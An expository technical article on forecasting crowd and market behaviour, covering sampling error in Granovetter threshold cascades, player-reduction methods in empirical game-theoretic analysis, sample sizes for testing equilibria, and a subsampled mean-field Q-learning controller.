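Interviewing more people can't correct errors in their answers. Suppose the true spread of thresholds is 12 points, so the riot stops at 4 per cent of the crowd, and each person misreports their threshold by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The reported thresholds then have a spread of √(12² + 5²) = 13 points, and the observer confidently forecasts that everyone will riot.

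### The slope where the curve meets the diagonal

Far from the jump, a modest sample is enough. Suppose the sample happens to contain slightly too many people with low thresholds, so that the estimated curve is too high by an amount e near the crossing. The forecast then has e too many people joining directly. They bring in a further s × e, where s is the slope of the curve at the crossing, and those people bring in s² × e. The total error is

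e + se + s²e + … = e / (1 − s)

If s is 0.2, each round of reactions is a fifth of the one before, and the final error is only 1.25 times the sampling error. If s is 0.9, it is ten times the sampling error. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, derive the corresponding variance for large crowds drawn at random. When nobody joins unconditionally it is F(1 − F) / (N(1 − s)²), the ordinary sampling variance divided by (1 − s)². A forecast based on k sampled thresholds has the same variance with k in place of N. For Granovetter's bell curve with a mean of 25:

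| Spread of thresholds (points) | Final share rioting | Slope at the crossing | Sampling error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| 11 | 1.7% | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 4.0% | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 12.2 | 5.5% | 0.91 | 11 |
| 12.5 | nearly 100% | 0 | 1 |

The last row is misleading on its own. With a spread of 12.5, the only crossing is near 100 per cent, where the curve is flat, but at around 6 per cent participation the curve is only 0.4 points above the diagonal. A curve estimated from a sample of 1,000 thresholds is typically off by 0.8 points there, so it can easily show a crossing that doesn't exist. The observer has to check both the slope where the riot stops and the narrowest gap between the curve and the diagonal before that point.

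A point where the curve crosses the diagonal with a slope above 1 is a tipping point, because reactions there amplify any difference. With a spread of 10, the curve has a tipping point at about 14 per cent. If some event got the 13 per cent with the lowest thresholds to riot, nobody else would follow, but if it got the lowest 15 per cent to riot, everybody would.

Two markets can end with the same share of programs selling, yet one can be much harder to forecast. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* criticises bell-curve thresholds for usually predicting that nobody or everybody acts, and divides people instead into those certain to act, those certain not to, and those who depend on others. Suppose 20 per cent of the programs in a market sell regardless, 40 per cent never sell, and the other 40 per cent have thresholds spread evenly from 0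 to 100 per cent. The curve F(r) = 0.2 + 0.4r meets the diagonal at one third, so one third of the programs end up selling. In a second market, 3.3 per cent sell regardless, 6.7 per cent never sell, and 90 per cent follow others. One third end up selling there too, but the outcome is harder to forecast because the slope is 0.9 instead of 0.4.

To forecast the final share within three percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the regulator needs to sample about 2,600 thresholds in the first market and 95,000 in the second, if both are very large. If each market has 10,000 programs, sampling without replacement reduces these numbers to about 2,100 and 9,000. If programs did not react to one another, a sample of 950 would be enough for a very large market.

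When the slope is exactly 1, the formula breaks down, and making the crowd bigger does not help. Ishikawa and Fontanari analyse a crowd in which one ninth of the people act unconditionally and the rest have thresholds clustered around 50 per cent. The curve touches the diagonal at 25 per cent participation. As N grows, the share of randomly drawn crowds that reach full participation approaches one half, and the rest stop near 25 per cent. The convergence is slow. In simulations with ten million agents, the chance of full participation was still visibly below one half.

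Macy and Evtushenko found the same kind of split in Granovetter's example. They drew riot thresholds for 100 crowds of 100 people from a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 12.2. Almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot failed in the rest. Crowds of 1,000 were no easier to predict.

### People who don't follow their thresholds exactly

These results depend on people who never join one step early. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the exact rule with a probability of joining,

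p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.2 × (T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold and L the share already active, both in percentage points. A person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter among a hundred people now joins with probability 0.45 at each step, instead of waiting forever. People can also drop out. Averaged over all situations, the new rule departs from the exact one about 3 per cent of the time.

Near the jump, random joining made the larger crowds easier to predict. With a mean threshold of 25 and a spread of 12.2, crowds of 100 all converged on full participation, usually within 25 steps, and crowds of 1,000 did so within 10. Random joiners carried the riot across gaps that would otherwise have stopped it. Crowds of ten remained unpredictable because they had too few people to supply the random joiners.

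The randomness made the outcome less predictable for other crowds. When a crowd has too few people with low thresholds, the exact model reliably predicts that a riot will fail to spread. With randomness, a few people joining by chance sometimes set off a riot in some of these crowds. The fragility of Granovetter's hundred people therefore comes partly from the assumption that they follow their thresholds exactly. This offers the regulator little reassurance, since a trading program with a coded sell rule may do just that.

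### How well people have predicted cascades

Threshold models have done well in the laboratory, where experimenters set the incentives. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) ran 54 small societies, most of them with 20 members. In each period, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but over time more and more members earned more from green. Mismatched pairs paid a penalty, which was largest for those who switched early. The tipping threshold is the share of switchers at which even people who expect to have no influence on others gain by switching. In this experiment it was 0.5 − 0.5b/p, where b is the benefit of the preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty.

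The model predicted that societies would change colour if this threshold was below about 35 per cent and would rarely do so above it. It was right for 96 per cent of the societies. According to the researchers' summary in VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, eleven of the twelve societies with thresholds of 23 or 30 per cent changed, and none of the six with a threshold of 43 per cent did.

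The same summary shows that measuring payoffs can miss a lot. With the threshold still at 43 per cent, a poll of members' preferences, or public information about them, led ten of twelve societies to change. The payoffs were the same, but people now expected different things of each other, and this shifted the point at which each was willing to switch.

Outside the laboratory, researchers first have to measure people's thresholds. Tănase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2026), in *Integrating behavioural experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, asked about 300 people to choose between messaging apps, and about 300 others to choose between energy policies, while varying how many of their friends or peers had supposedly adopted each one. They estimated how strongly each person resisted an option and how much each additional adopter counted, then divided the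 first by the second to get the threshold. These thresholds predicted choices held back from the estimation better than random thresholds did.

The threshold distributions differed sharply between products. Other people's choices could change the decision in 61 per cent of the person–app pairs but only 20 per cent of the person–policy pairs. A curve measured for one product is therefore a poor guide to another. A sample of three hundred thresholds is plenty where the curve's slope is low. But if the spread of thresholds is 12.2 points, the standard error of its estimate is 0.5 points, which is too large to tell which side of Granovetter's jump a crowd is on.

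A single curve also assumes that everybody sees the whole crowd. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers, the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99 usually ended with one rioter instead of a hundred. The altered crowd, which had stopped at one rioter without this change, rarely exceeded ten. Where people react only to their contacts, a forecaster also needs to know the network. In *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, Ormerod and Evans (2011) simulated threshold cascades on three kinds of network and tried to predict their size in advance. They could explain 32 per cent of the variance on random networks, 40 per cent on small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long ones) and 46 per cent on scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many links.

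Small errors in the network can distort a forecast as much as small errors in the thresholds. Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2024), in *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error*, studied a simpler process, in which each affected person passes something on to each contact with a fixed probability. On a travel network for the southwestern United States, keeping only the links used by at least six travellers, instead of at least five, led to a forecast 56 per cent too low.

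Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict the size of cascades on Twitter in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They used more data on users, content and past performance than anyone had before, but their best models still explained less than half of the variance in cascade size. They separate error that better data or models could remove from error inherent in the system, and conclude that the realistic limit on accuracy is not far above what they achieved.

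*Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) predicts whether a cascade that has already reached k shares will reach 2k. This is easier than guessing the final size from the first few shares, which is close to hopeless because almost all cascades stay small. A forecaster who waits for k shares knows that the cascade has got past every gap in the thresholds up to that point, which a sample of thresholds taken beforehand may not reveal.

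## Simulated markets analysed as games with fewer players

Threshold models take each agent's rule as given, but the owners of trading programs choose their rules and tend to drop ones that lose money. To forecast which rules they will settle on, a regulator needs to know what each rule earns against every mixture of the others. No formula gives those earnings in a realistic market, so researchers simulate the market, let programs trade in it and record the profits. They then treat each trading rule as a strategy and compute a Nash equilibrium from the recorded profits. This approach is called empirical game-theoretic analysis, and its main difficulty is the number of combinations of rules to simulate.

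A profile states how many agents play each strategy. A symmetric game with N agents and S strategies has

(N + S − 1)! / (N! × (S − 1)!)

profiles. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, work out that 15 agents with 15 strategies have over 77 million. At one second each, simulating them all would take more than two years. Most researchers therefore compared only three or four strategies. One team did compare 14 strategies in a 16-agent continuous double auction, a market where buyers and sellers can post offers at any moment, as on a stock exchange. That game has 68 million profiles, and the team cut the number to 2,380 by analysing it as a game with four players.

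Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005), in *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*, had run into the problem as entrants in the Trading Agent Competition, an annual contest in which eight programs bid for flights, hotels and entertainment. They wanted to compare 35 versions of their own program, which gave 118 million profiles. At about ten minutes per game and a dozen games per profile, simulating them all would have taken about 236 million hours. A four-player version of the game has 73,815 profiles, and a two-player version has 630.

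Player reduction means replacing a large game with one that has fewer players. The analyst finds an equilibrium of the small game and uses it as an approximate equilibrium of the large one.

### Why the exact numbers may not matter

Player reduction relies on payoffs changing smoothly with the number of agents using each strategy. For example, a trader's profit should hardly change if 37 of its 99 rivals follow the price instead of 36.

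Kearns and Mansour (2002), in *Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence*, give a related condition. Each player's payoff depends on the player's own action and on a summary of what everybody does, such as the share of votes for a candidate. The influence of player i is the largest change in the summary that i can cause alone:

τᵢ = largest value, over everyone's actions x, of |summary(x with i playing 0) − summary(x with i playing 1)|

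A player's influence is the most they can change the summary by changing their own action. In a vote among N people, it is 1/N. A game has bounded influence if no player's influence exceeds some small τ. If payoffs change by at most ρ per unit change in the summary, one player can change another's payoff by at most τρ. Kearns and Mansour's algorithm finds a set of strategies whose exploitability (the most anyone could gain by changing alone) is of order ε + τρ, where a smaller ε takes more computing time. In the two-road example, τ is 1/1,000 and ρ is 40 minutes, so τρ is 2.4 seconds. A trader who owns half the shares has an influence of about one half, so the guarantee is very weak.

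A population can behave in very different ways that all have low exploitability. In Granovetter's crowd of a hundred, suppose each person's gain from joining rises smoothly with the number already rioting and reaches zero at that person's threshold. When only one person is rioting, the person with threshold 1 gains almost nothing by joining, so one rioter and a hundred rioters are both close to equilibrium.

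### Letting each player choose for a block of agents

In the hierarchical reduction of Wellman and colleagues, each of k players chooses a strategy for N/k agents at once. If cⱼ of the k players choose strategy j, the payoff to strategy s is

hierarchical payoff(s; c₁, …, c_S) = u(s; (N/k)c₁, …, (N/k)c_S)

where u is the payoff in the full game. Take 25 agents, five players and three strategies, A, B and C. If two players choose A, one chooses B and two choose C, each player stands for five agents. The analyst simulates a market with ten agents on A, five on B and ten on C, and uses the payoffs from that market.

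Wellman and colleagues checked the method on an auction with a known solution. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder's private value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each decides what fraction of it to bid. With N bidders the equilibrium fraction is (N − 1)/N, because more rivals force everyone to bid higher. The reduced game has its equilibrium at

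N(k − 1) / (k + N(k − 1))

When four bidders are reduced to two players, the equilibrium bid is 2/3 of a bidder's value, compared with 3/4 in the full auction and 1/2 in an actual two-bidder auction. If four bidders all bid 1/2 of their value, the exploitability is nearly ten times what it is when they all bid 2/3. When 25 bidders are reduced to five players, the equilibrium is 0.952, compared with 0.960 in the full auction and 0.8 in an actual five-bidder auction.

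They also proved that a larger k always gives lower exploitability in this auction, but there is no such guarantee for games in general. In the worst case, an equilibrium of the reduced game can be arbitrarily far from equilibrium in the full game, and the reduced game may have nothing resembling an equilibrium of the full game.

### Real equilibria missed and false ones invented

In the hierarchical game, the analyst checks whether a block of N/k agents gains by changing strategy together, whereas a Nash equilibrium of the full game requires that no single agent gains by changing strategy alone. The results of these two checks can be very different.

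Wiedenbeck and Wellman illustrate this with agents who build a network by paying for links. In a numerical version of their example, suppose the network works if at least three of the 25 agents maintain links. Each agent who maintains links pays 1, and all 25 agents receive 3 when the network works.

In the full game, it is an equilibrium for nobody to maintain links, because one agent cannot make the network work and so gains nothing by starting alone. In the five-player game, a player who starts maintaining links brings in five agents, each of whom pays 1 and receives 3, so the analyst misses this equilibrium.

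Now suppose one of the five players maintains links and the other four don't. If that player stops, five agents stop and the network fails, so the player continues. The other players receive 3 without maintaining links. The analyst records an equilibrium with five agents maintaining links. In the full game, any one of those five agents could stop and save 1, because the other four would keep the network working.

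The two-road example also has a false equilibrium. If the 1,000 drivers are reduced to ten players with 100 cars each, and four players take the narrow road, the trip there takes 26 minutes. A fifth player's 100 cars would raise that to 30 minutes, the same as on the wide road, so no player gains by switching. But in the city, a single driver could switch to the narrow road and save almost four minutes.

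### One agent against everyone else

The obvious remedy is to let each player control a single agent. Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer (2008), in *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation*, introduced the twins reduction, which has two players. Each one controls one agent and treats the opponent as all the rest:

twins payoff(s against s′) = u(s; one agent on s, N − 1 agents on s′)

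With 25 agents, the payoff to A against B comes from a market with one agent on A and 24 on B, and the payoff to B against A comes from a market with 24 on A and one on B. The game has only two players, so it has no counterpart to the profile with two players on A, one on B and two on C.

That restriction matters when a strategy does well only in a mixed market. For example, a program that earns money by buying from sellers and selling to buyers looks worthless in the twins game, because it faces either 24 buyers or 24 sellers.

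Wiedenbeck and Wellman's deviation-preserving reduction keeps the single agent but allows more than two players. Each player controls one agent, and the other k − 1 players share the remaining N − 1 agents equally. Writing q for (N − 1)/(k − 1), the payoff to strategy i is

deviation-preserving payoff(i; c₁, …, c_S) = u(i; qc₁, …, q(cᵢ − 1) + 1, …, qc_S)

With 25 agents and five players, q = 24/4 = 6. In the profile with two players on A, one on B and two on C, a player on A sees one other player on A, one on B and two on C. Those stand for 6, 6 and 12 agents. Adding the player's own agent gives 7 on A, 6 on B and 12 on C. The payoffs to B and C come from two other simulated markets, so the method needs more profiles than hierarchical reduction:

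| Method | Markets simulated for the profile 2 A, 1 B, 2 C | All profiles for 25 agents, 3 strategies, 5 players | All profiles for 16 agents, 14 strategies, 4 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | – | 351 | 68 million |
| Hierarchical | 10 A, 5 B, 10 C | 21 | 2,380 |
| Twins (always 2 players) | none | 9 | 196 |
| Deviation-preserving | 7 A, 6 B, 12 C for the payoff to A; 12 A, 1 B, 12 C for B; 12 A, 6 B, 7 C for C | 45 | 7,840 |

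The number of profiles is S × (k + S − 2)! / ((k − 1)! × (S − 1)!), which is at most S times the number for hierarchical reduction with the same k. Wiedenbeck and Wellman also tried simulating only one of several profiles that differ by a single agent's move, which required less computation and performed about as well.

Everybody playing s is an equilibrium of the reduced game if and only if it is an equilibrium of the full game, because in both games the analyst compares what an agent gets when all N play s with what it gets by deviating while the other N − 1 still play s. Twins reduction also has this property, since it is the deviation-preserving reduction with k = 2.

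There is no such guarantee in general for equilibria that mix strategies. In the road game, suppose all drivers choose the narrow road with the same probability. The equilibrium probability in the full game is 499/999, just under one half. The deviation-preserving game with ten players still gives exactly this probability, because trip time is linear in the number of cars. The hierarchical game gives 4/9. If all 1,000 drivers used that probability, one of them could save 1.2 minutes by always taking the narrow road.

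### What the reductions save

All three reductions still simulate all N agents. They save on the number of profiles.

Suppose the regulator's 10,000 programs choose among three trading rules. There are about 50 million profiles, and a deviation-preserving reduction to ten players needs 165. Each of those 165 is a full market with 10,000 programs in it, and the analyst usually has to run it many times because the profits are noisy. This is a great saving if the programs are quick to run. It is much less useful if every program is a language-model agent, since one time step of one market then takes 10,000 decisions. (The learning method of Anand and colleagues, in contrast, trains on a small system of k agents.)

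*Approximate Game Theoretic Analysis for Large Simulation-Based Games* (Wiedenbeck, 2014) describes a way to account for noise in the simulated payoffs. The analyst redraws the recorded payoffs at random, with replacement, to build many alternative versions of the estimated game, then computes the exploitability of a candidate equilibrium in each version and takes the 95th percentile as an upper bound. This bound accounts for the error from running too few simulations but not the error from reducing the number of players.

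### How well the reductions did in 2012

Wiedenbeck and Wellman used games small enough to solve in full, because judging a reduction requires knowing the right answer. Most had 12 agents and six strategies, giving 6,188 profiles. They generated 250 games in each of three classes: congestion games; local-effect games, where an action's payoff also depends on how many agents choose related actions; and credit-network games, where agents decide whom to lend to and some borrowers default. For each game, they computed an equilibrium of the reduced game, had every agent in the full game play it, and measured its exploitability.

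In every class of games, deviation-preserving reduction had lower exploitability than the closest-sized hierarchical reduction that used at least as many profiles. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant. With three players it also did better than twins reduction in every class, though in credit networks the difference could have been due to chance. The original version of twins reduction, in which Ficici and colleagues estimate payoffs by fitting a straight line to randomly chosen profiles, had about ten times the exploitability of the other methods. The twins game uses payoffs from profiles in which nearly everybody plays the same strategy, and random profiles are rarely like that.

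Wiedenbeck and Wellman also compared the reduced and full equilibria directly. Four-player hierarchical reduction and three-player deviation-preserving reduction both need 126 profiles here, so the comparison is fair. The distance in the table is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of strategy probabilities, and it can be at most 1.41.

| Game class | Distance, hierarchical | Distance, deviation-preserving | Strategies wrongly included or left out, hierarchical | Strategies wrongly included or left out, deviation-preserving |
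|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 0.117 | 0.039 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Local-effect | 0.117 | 0.064 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Credit network | 0.860 | 0.690 | 3.72 | 1.64 |

In credit networks, neither method came close to the full-game equilibrium, and with six players hierarchical reduction was the closer of the two (0.467 against 0.564). Part of the distance may arise because a game can have several equilibria and Wiedenbeck and Wellman computed only one per game.

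The reductions can also mislead an analyst who wants to discard bad strategies. Many strategies were dominated in the twins version of the credit-network games, meaning that each was always worse than some alternative, but none was dominated in the full games. A deviation-preserving reduction with four players almost entirely removed this error.

Twelve agents are a weak test of a method for large markets. The 2012 paper also tests congestion games with 100 agents and two strategies, where deviation-preserving reduction again did clearly better. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that Brinkman analysed financial markets with up to 216 agents as games with four or six players. The exploitability added by the reduction was small compared with the models' own randomness.

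### Learning the payoffs instead

With player reduction, the analyst must simulate a particular set of profiles and then discards most of the resulting payoffs. In the 25-agent example, simulating the market with 7 agents on A, 6 on B and 12 on C gives payoffs for all three strategies, but the analyst uses only the payoff to A. *A Regression Approach for Modeling Games with Many Symmetric Players* (Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman, 2018) proposed fitting a function to whatever profiles are available. The function predicts the payoff from the number of agents on each strategy, so the analyst can use every simulated payoff and spread the runs over many profiles.

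The functions Wiedenbeck and colleagues first fitted had low average error but led to surprisingly bad equilibria. The errors were concentrated in profiles where zero or one agents play some strategy. These profiles matter a great deal because most equilibria use only a few of the available strategies. They are rare in a random selection, so the researchers had to deliberately include many more of them.

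Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, changed what the function predicts. To find an equilibrium, the analyst needs the expected payoff of each strategy when everybody else draws a strategy from the same mixture, for instance 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B. Calculating this expectation exactly means averaging over all profiles. Sokota and colleagues train a neural network to predict it directly:

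1. Choose many mixtures at random. For each, draw one profile from the mixture and simulate it.
2. Train the network to predict payoffs from the mixture. A single profile is a very noisy guide to the average, but the noise cancels over many similar mixtures.
3. Find an equilibrium using the network's predictions.
4. Simulate more profiles from mixtures close to that equilibrium, retrain and solve again. They did this ten times.

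Sokota and colleagues used at most 5,000 of the 4.6 million possible profiles in games with 100 players and five strategies. Their method matched the earlier regression method on congestion games and found equilibria with much lower exploitability on games with more irregular payoffs. It also worked with 10,000 players. In one class of games, the results improved as players were added, although they do not expect this in general. Performance fell off faster when there were about as many strategies as players.

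They took the payoffs in these tests from formulas, with random noise added in some. An analyst with a real market simulator would still have to run all 10,000 agents for every profile. They recommend checking each candidate equilibrium by simulating many profiles drawn from it, and used 1,000 in their tests. The resulting estimates of exploitability were accurate in congestion games but often too high in the irregular ones.

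Faster computation has also reduced the need for approximation. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, made the search for equilibria in symmetric games about ten thousand times faster, and a game with 100 players and six strategies now fits in memory. Filling its payoff table still requires payoffs against about 92 million combinations of opponents' strategies, which would take almost three years to simulate at one second each. Exact solution is therefore practical for games with a payoff formula or a very fast simulator. For populations whose members are not all alike, Li and Wellman (2020), in *Structure Learning for Approximate Solution of Many-Player Games*, use payoff data to sort the players into roles or to find which players affect one another.

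Much recent work studies games with two players and many strategies. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes a popular way to expand the set of strategies. Researchers solve the game for a few strategies, look for a new one that does well against the solution, add it and solve again. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) applies simulation-based analysis to pairs of pricing programs. The most computationally demanding part of such studies is filling in the table of payoffs for every pairing of the two players' strategies.

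Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, simulate only the payoffs that matter for the equilibrium and predict the rest with a model trained on earlier simulations. They start from the known result that if no estimated payoff is off by more than δ, an equilibrium of the estimated game has an exploitability of at most 2δ in the true game. The bound is 2δ because a player's current strategy may look δ better than it is and the best alternative δ worse. One badly estimated payoff makes this bound large, even if that payoff is for a strategy nobody plays.

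Lanier and colleagues replace δ by an average. For each of a player's strategies i, they add up the payoff errors against every opposing strategy j, weighted by the probability qⱼ that the opponent plays j:

exploitability ≤ 2 × largest value, over strategies i, of Σⱼ |errorᵢⱼ| qⱼ

An error of 0.3 against a strategy that the opponent plays 1 per cent of the time adds only 0.003 to the sum. In three artificial games, the new bounds were four to six times tighter than the old one. With the same number of simulations, the method also found less exploitable equilibria than three established ways of choosing what to simulate. The idea seems just as relevant to games with many players, but the proofs and tests cover only two-player games.

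### How many rounds reveal an equilibrium

A regulator may also want to know whether an existing population is near equilibrium. The regulator knows the payoffs and sees every trader's actions, but not the probabilities with which the traders choose them. The sample then consists of R rounds of play, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, studied two players with S strategies each. Draw R actions from each player's equilibrium strategy and replace the strategy by the shares in the sample. Lipton and colleagues proved that the result can be an equilibrium to within ε if

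R ≥ 12 ln S / ε²

For 100 strategies and ε = 0.1, this is about 5,530 rounds. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each possible deviation and a union bound over all of them, so the number of rounds depends on S only through its logarithm. It establishes that some samples of this size succeed. By the same calculation, a sample of about 7,750 rounds succeeds with probability at least 95 per cent.

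Their version for N players requires 3N² ln(N²S)/ε² rounds. For 10,000 traders with three strategies and ε = 0.1, that is about 590 billion. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, brought the number down enormously by showing that errors in estimating many opponents do not pile up. For one player and one action, the chance that the payoff against the sampled shares is off by ε or more is at most 4 exp(−Rε²/2)/ε, however many opponents there are. If the traders are playing an equilibrium, the sampled shares form one to within ε, with probability at least 1 − α, when

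R > (8/ε²) × ln(8NS / (αε))

With α = 0.05, the 10,000 traders need about 14,150 rounds. Babichenko and colleagues also show that the logarithmic growth in N and S is unavoidable.

Testing play of unknown quality takes more rounds. The regulator calculates each trader's share of rounds on each action, treats the shares as the trader's strategy and computes the exploitability. The answer is "near equilibrium" if it is at most δ + ε/2. This test correctly accepts play with exploitability of at most δ and rejects play with exploitability above δ + ε, each with probability at least 1 − α, if

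R > (72/ε²) × ln(24N(S + 1) / (αε))

Play between the two limits may get either answer, because no finite sample can separate cases that are arbitrarily close. The formula gives about 137,000 rounds for the 10,000 traders and about 170,000 for a million traders. The traders must keep the same strategies throughout and draw their actions independently, which are demanding conditions for programs that learn.

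Babichenko and colleagues point out that the first of their two formulas also gives the population size needed. Suppose each player is replaced by a group of R identical agents, each of whom draws one action from that player's equilibrium strategy and keeps it. If R is large enough, the shares of each group playing each action form an approximate equilibrium. For a market of buyers and sellers with three strategies each and the same ε and α, about 7,340 agents on each side are enough.

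Independence fails if all the programs read the same headline. A suitable benchmark is then a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal suggests an action to each player and nobody gains by departing from the suggestion. The test for it keeps the actions of each round together instead of treating the traders separately, and requires

R > (8/ε²) × (S ln S + ln N + ln(1/α))

For 10,000 traders with three strategies, this is about 12,400 rounds, fewer than the test for independent play needs. With 100 strategies it is about 378,000, because a player can depart from each suggestion in a different way, and the number of such plans grows very quickly with S. Babichenko and colleagues prove that any test for correlated equilibrium needs at least √(S/2) rounds, even with only two players.

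## A cooperative controller that looks at k of N agents

An electricity company manages 1,000 home batteries. Every few minutes it sets the price of power to high or low, and each battery, which is either full or empty, charges or waits. The company and the batteries share one reward, so nobody has to forecast how selfish players would end up behaving. The company wants a good rule for acting but can check only a few batteries at a time. Its error is the reward it loses by acting on a sample instead of seeing every battery.

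Anand and colleagues presented SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, their algorithm for such systems, at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference and proved a bound on how much reward it loses.

### Q-learning and its table

A controller that acts repeatedly has to weigh rewards now against rewards later. It usually does this by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a rule can earn a discounted total of at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so no rule can fall short of the best one by more than 10.

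Q-learning builds a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each joint state s and joint action a. The entry is the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Once the table is complete, the best action in any state is the one with the largest entry. The learner starts with zeros everywhere and repeatedly updates every entry:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × (average, over possible next states s′, of the largest Q(s′, a′))

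Each sweep through the table multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. After 100 sweeps with γ = 0.9, no entry is off by more than 0.0003.

As with the trading agents, the full table is far too large. Each battery has four combinations of state and action. The company also has four, made up of the current price and the choice to set the next one high or low, so the table has 4 × 4^1000 entries.

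Mean-field Q-learning tracks the configuration instead of every battery. The learner records the company's state and action, the state and action of one representative battery, and the configuration of the other 999. In this system the step introduces no error, because swapping two batteries changes nothing. The sizes of the two tables are:

| Batteries | Entries, ordinary Q-learning | Entries, mean-field Q-learning |
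|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 million | 3,520 |
| 100 | about 10^61 | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | about 10^603 | 2.7 billion |

A table for ten batteries is tiny, and SUBSAMPLE-MFQ takes advantage of this.

### Learning with k agents and acting among N

The algorithm has a learning phase and a running phase.

1. The learner simulates a system with the controller and only k agents. The reward is averaged over those k instead of all N.
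2. It fills in the table for this small system by repeated sweeps. It uses whichever of the two kinds of table is smaller, and it estimates each average by simulating m possible next states.
3. In the full system, the controller draws k agents at random at every step, and each agent draws k − 1 others to make a group of k with itself. Each looks up the best joint action for its group and carries out its own part.

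With 1,000 batteries and k = 20, the controller makes 20 observations per step and the batteries together make 19,000. If the controller observed every battery and each battery observed every other, the total would be a million.

If the company watched the same 20 batteries for a year and those 20 were unusual, it would base every decision on a misleading sample. Drawing a new sample for each decision means that a bad sample affects only one decision, and the next sample is probably better.

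Anand and Qu (2024) took the idea of sampling k agents partly from queueing theory. Their paper, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making*, is an earlier version in which only the controller acts. If a dispatcher sends each new job to a random server and the servers are busy 90 per cent of the time, about 59 per cent of them have at least five jobs. If the dispatcher instead looks at two random servers and picks the one with the shorter queue, that share falls to about 4 per cent in a very large system, so k = 2 gives most of the benefit in this problem.

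### What the agents may not do to each other

The bound holds only for systems with a particular structure. An agent's next state depends on its own state, its own action, the controller's state and chance. The controller's next state depends on the controller's own state and action, and chance. The reward has the form

r = r₀(controller's state and action) + (1/N) Σᵢ r₁(agent i's state and action, controller's state)

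The batteries therefore influence each other only through the company, which looks at some of them and sets the price for all.

The result depends mostly on this assumption. Since the reward is an average over agents, a small error in the configuration can only cause a small error in the reward. Other mean-field results require this as a separate assumption. The agents also move independently once the controller's state is fixed, so an error in the configuration can't directly grow, as it does in Granovetter's crowd, where each extra rioter brings in others.

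The two-road game doesn't have this structure, because a driver's trip time depends on how many others are on the road. The regulator's market doesn't have it either, because everybody's orders move the price. The battery system would lose it too if a power line failed whenever more than 700 batteries charged at once. The structure suits systems in which a centre sends out a signal and the agents respond separately. In one of Anand and Qu's examples, a regulator sets a target for electricity consumption and each household decides whether to reduce its use.

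The agents can be of different types if the learner treats each agent's type as part of its state. Anand and colleagues point out that extra types barely affect the bound, but they make the table much larger. With five makes of battery, each battery has 20 possible combinations of make, state and action, and the mean-field table for k = 10 grows from 3,520 entries to 553 million.

### The bound and where it comes from

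Let r be the largest possible reward, S and A the numbers of states and actions of each agent, and C the controller's number of actions. Anand and colleagues prove that the total discounted reward lost, compared with the best rule for someone who sees all N agents, is at most

r/(1−γ)² × √( (N−k+1)/(2Nk) × L ) + 4/√k

where L = ln( 40 r S A C k^(A+½) / (1−γ)² ). This holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(100e^k) over the simulations used for learning, provided that the learner simulates enough of them. The last term covers the error from learning by simulation. L grows very slowly with k, so when k is much smaller than N the bound falls roughly as 1/√k. When k approaches N, the factor N − k + 1 makes it fall faster.

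The proof has three parts.

**Similar configurations have similar values.** The proof uses total variation as the distance d between two configurations, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. Replacing one configuration with another at distance d changes the average reward by at most 2rd. After the agents move, the expected configurations are no further apart than before, because each agent's move depends only on itself and the controller. The gap in reward is therefore at most 2rd at every step, and the discounted sum of these gaps is at most 2rd/(1−γ).

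**A random sample has a similar configuration to the population.** The proof uses an inequality from Anand and Qu for sampling without replacement, which contains the same factor as Serfling's inequality. Combined with a union bound over the S × A combinations, it gives a distance of order √((N−k+1)/(2Nk)) between the two configurations.

Small errors add up over time. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss equals the average loss from a single decision divided by 1 − γ, which gives the second factor of 1/(1−γ).

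Total variation is a better measure here than relative entropy. For a sample of 100 batteries out of 1,000, bounding the total variation distance through relative entropy gives √(1 − k/N) ≈ 0.95, when the largest possible distance is 1. Direct sampling inequalities give a bound of about 0.16 at 95 per cent confidence.

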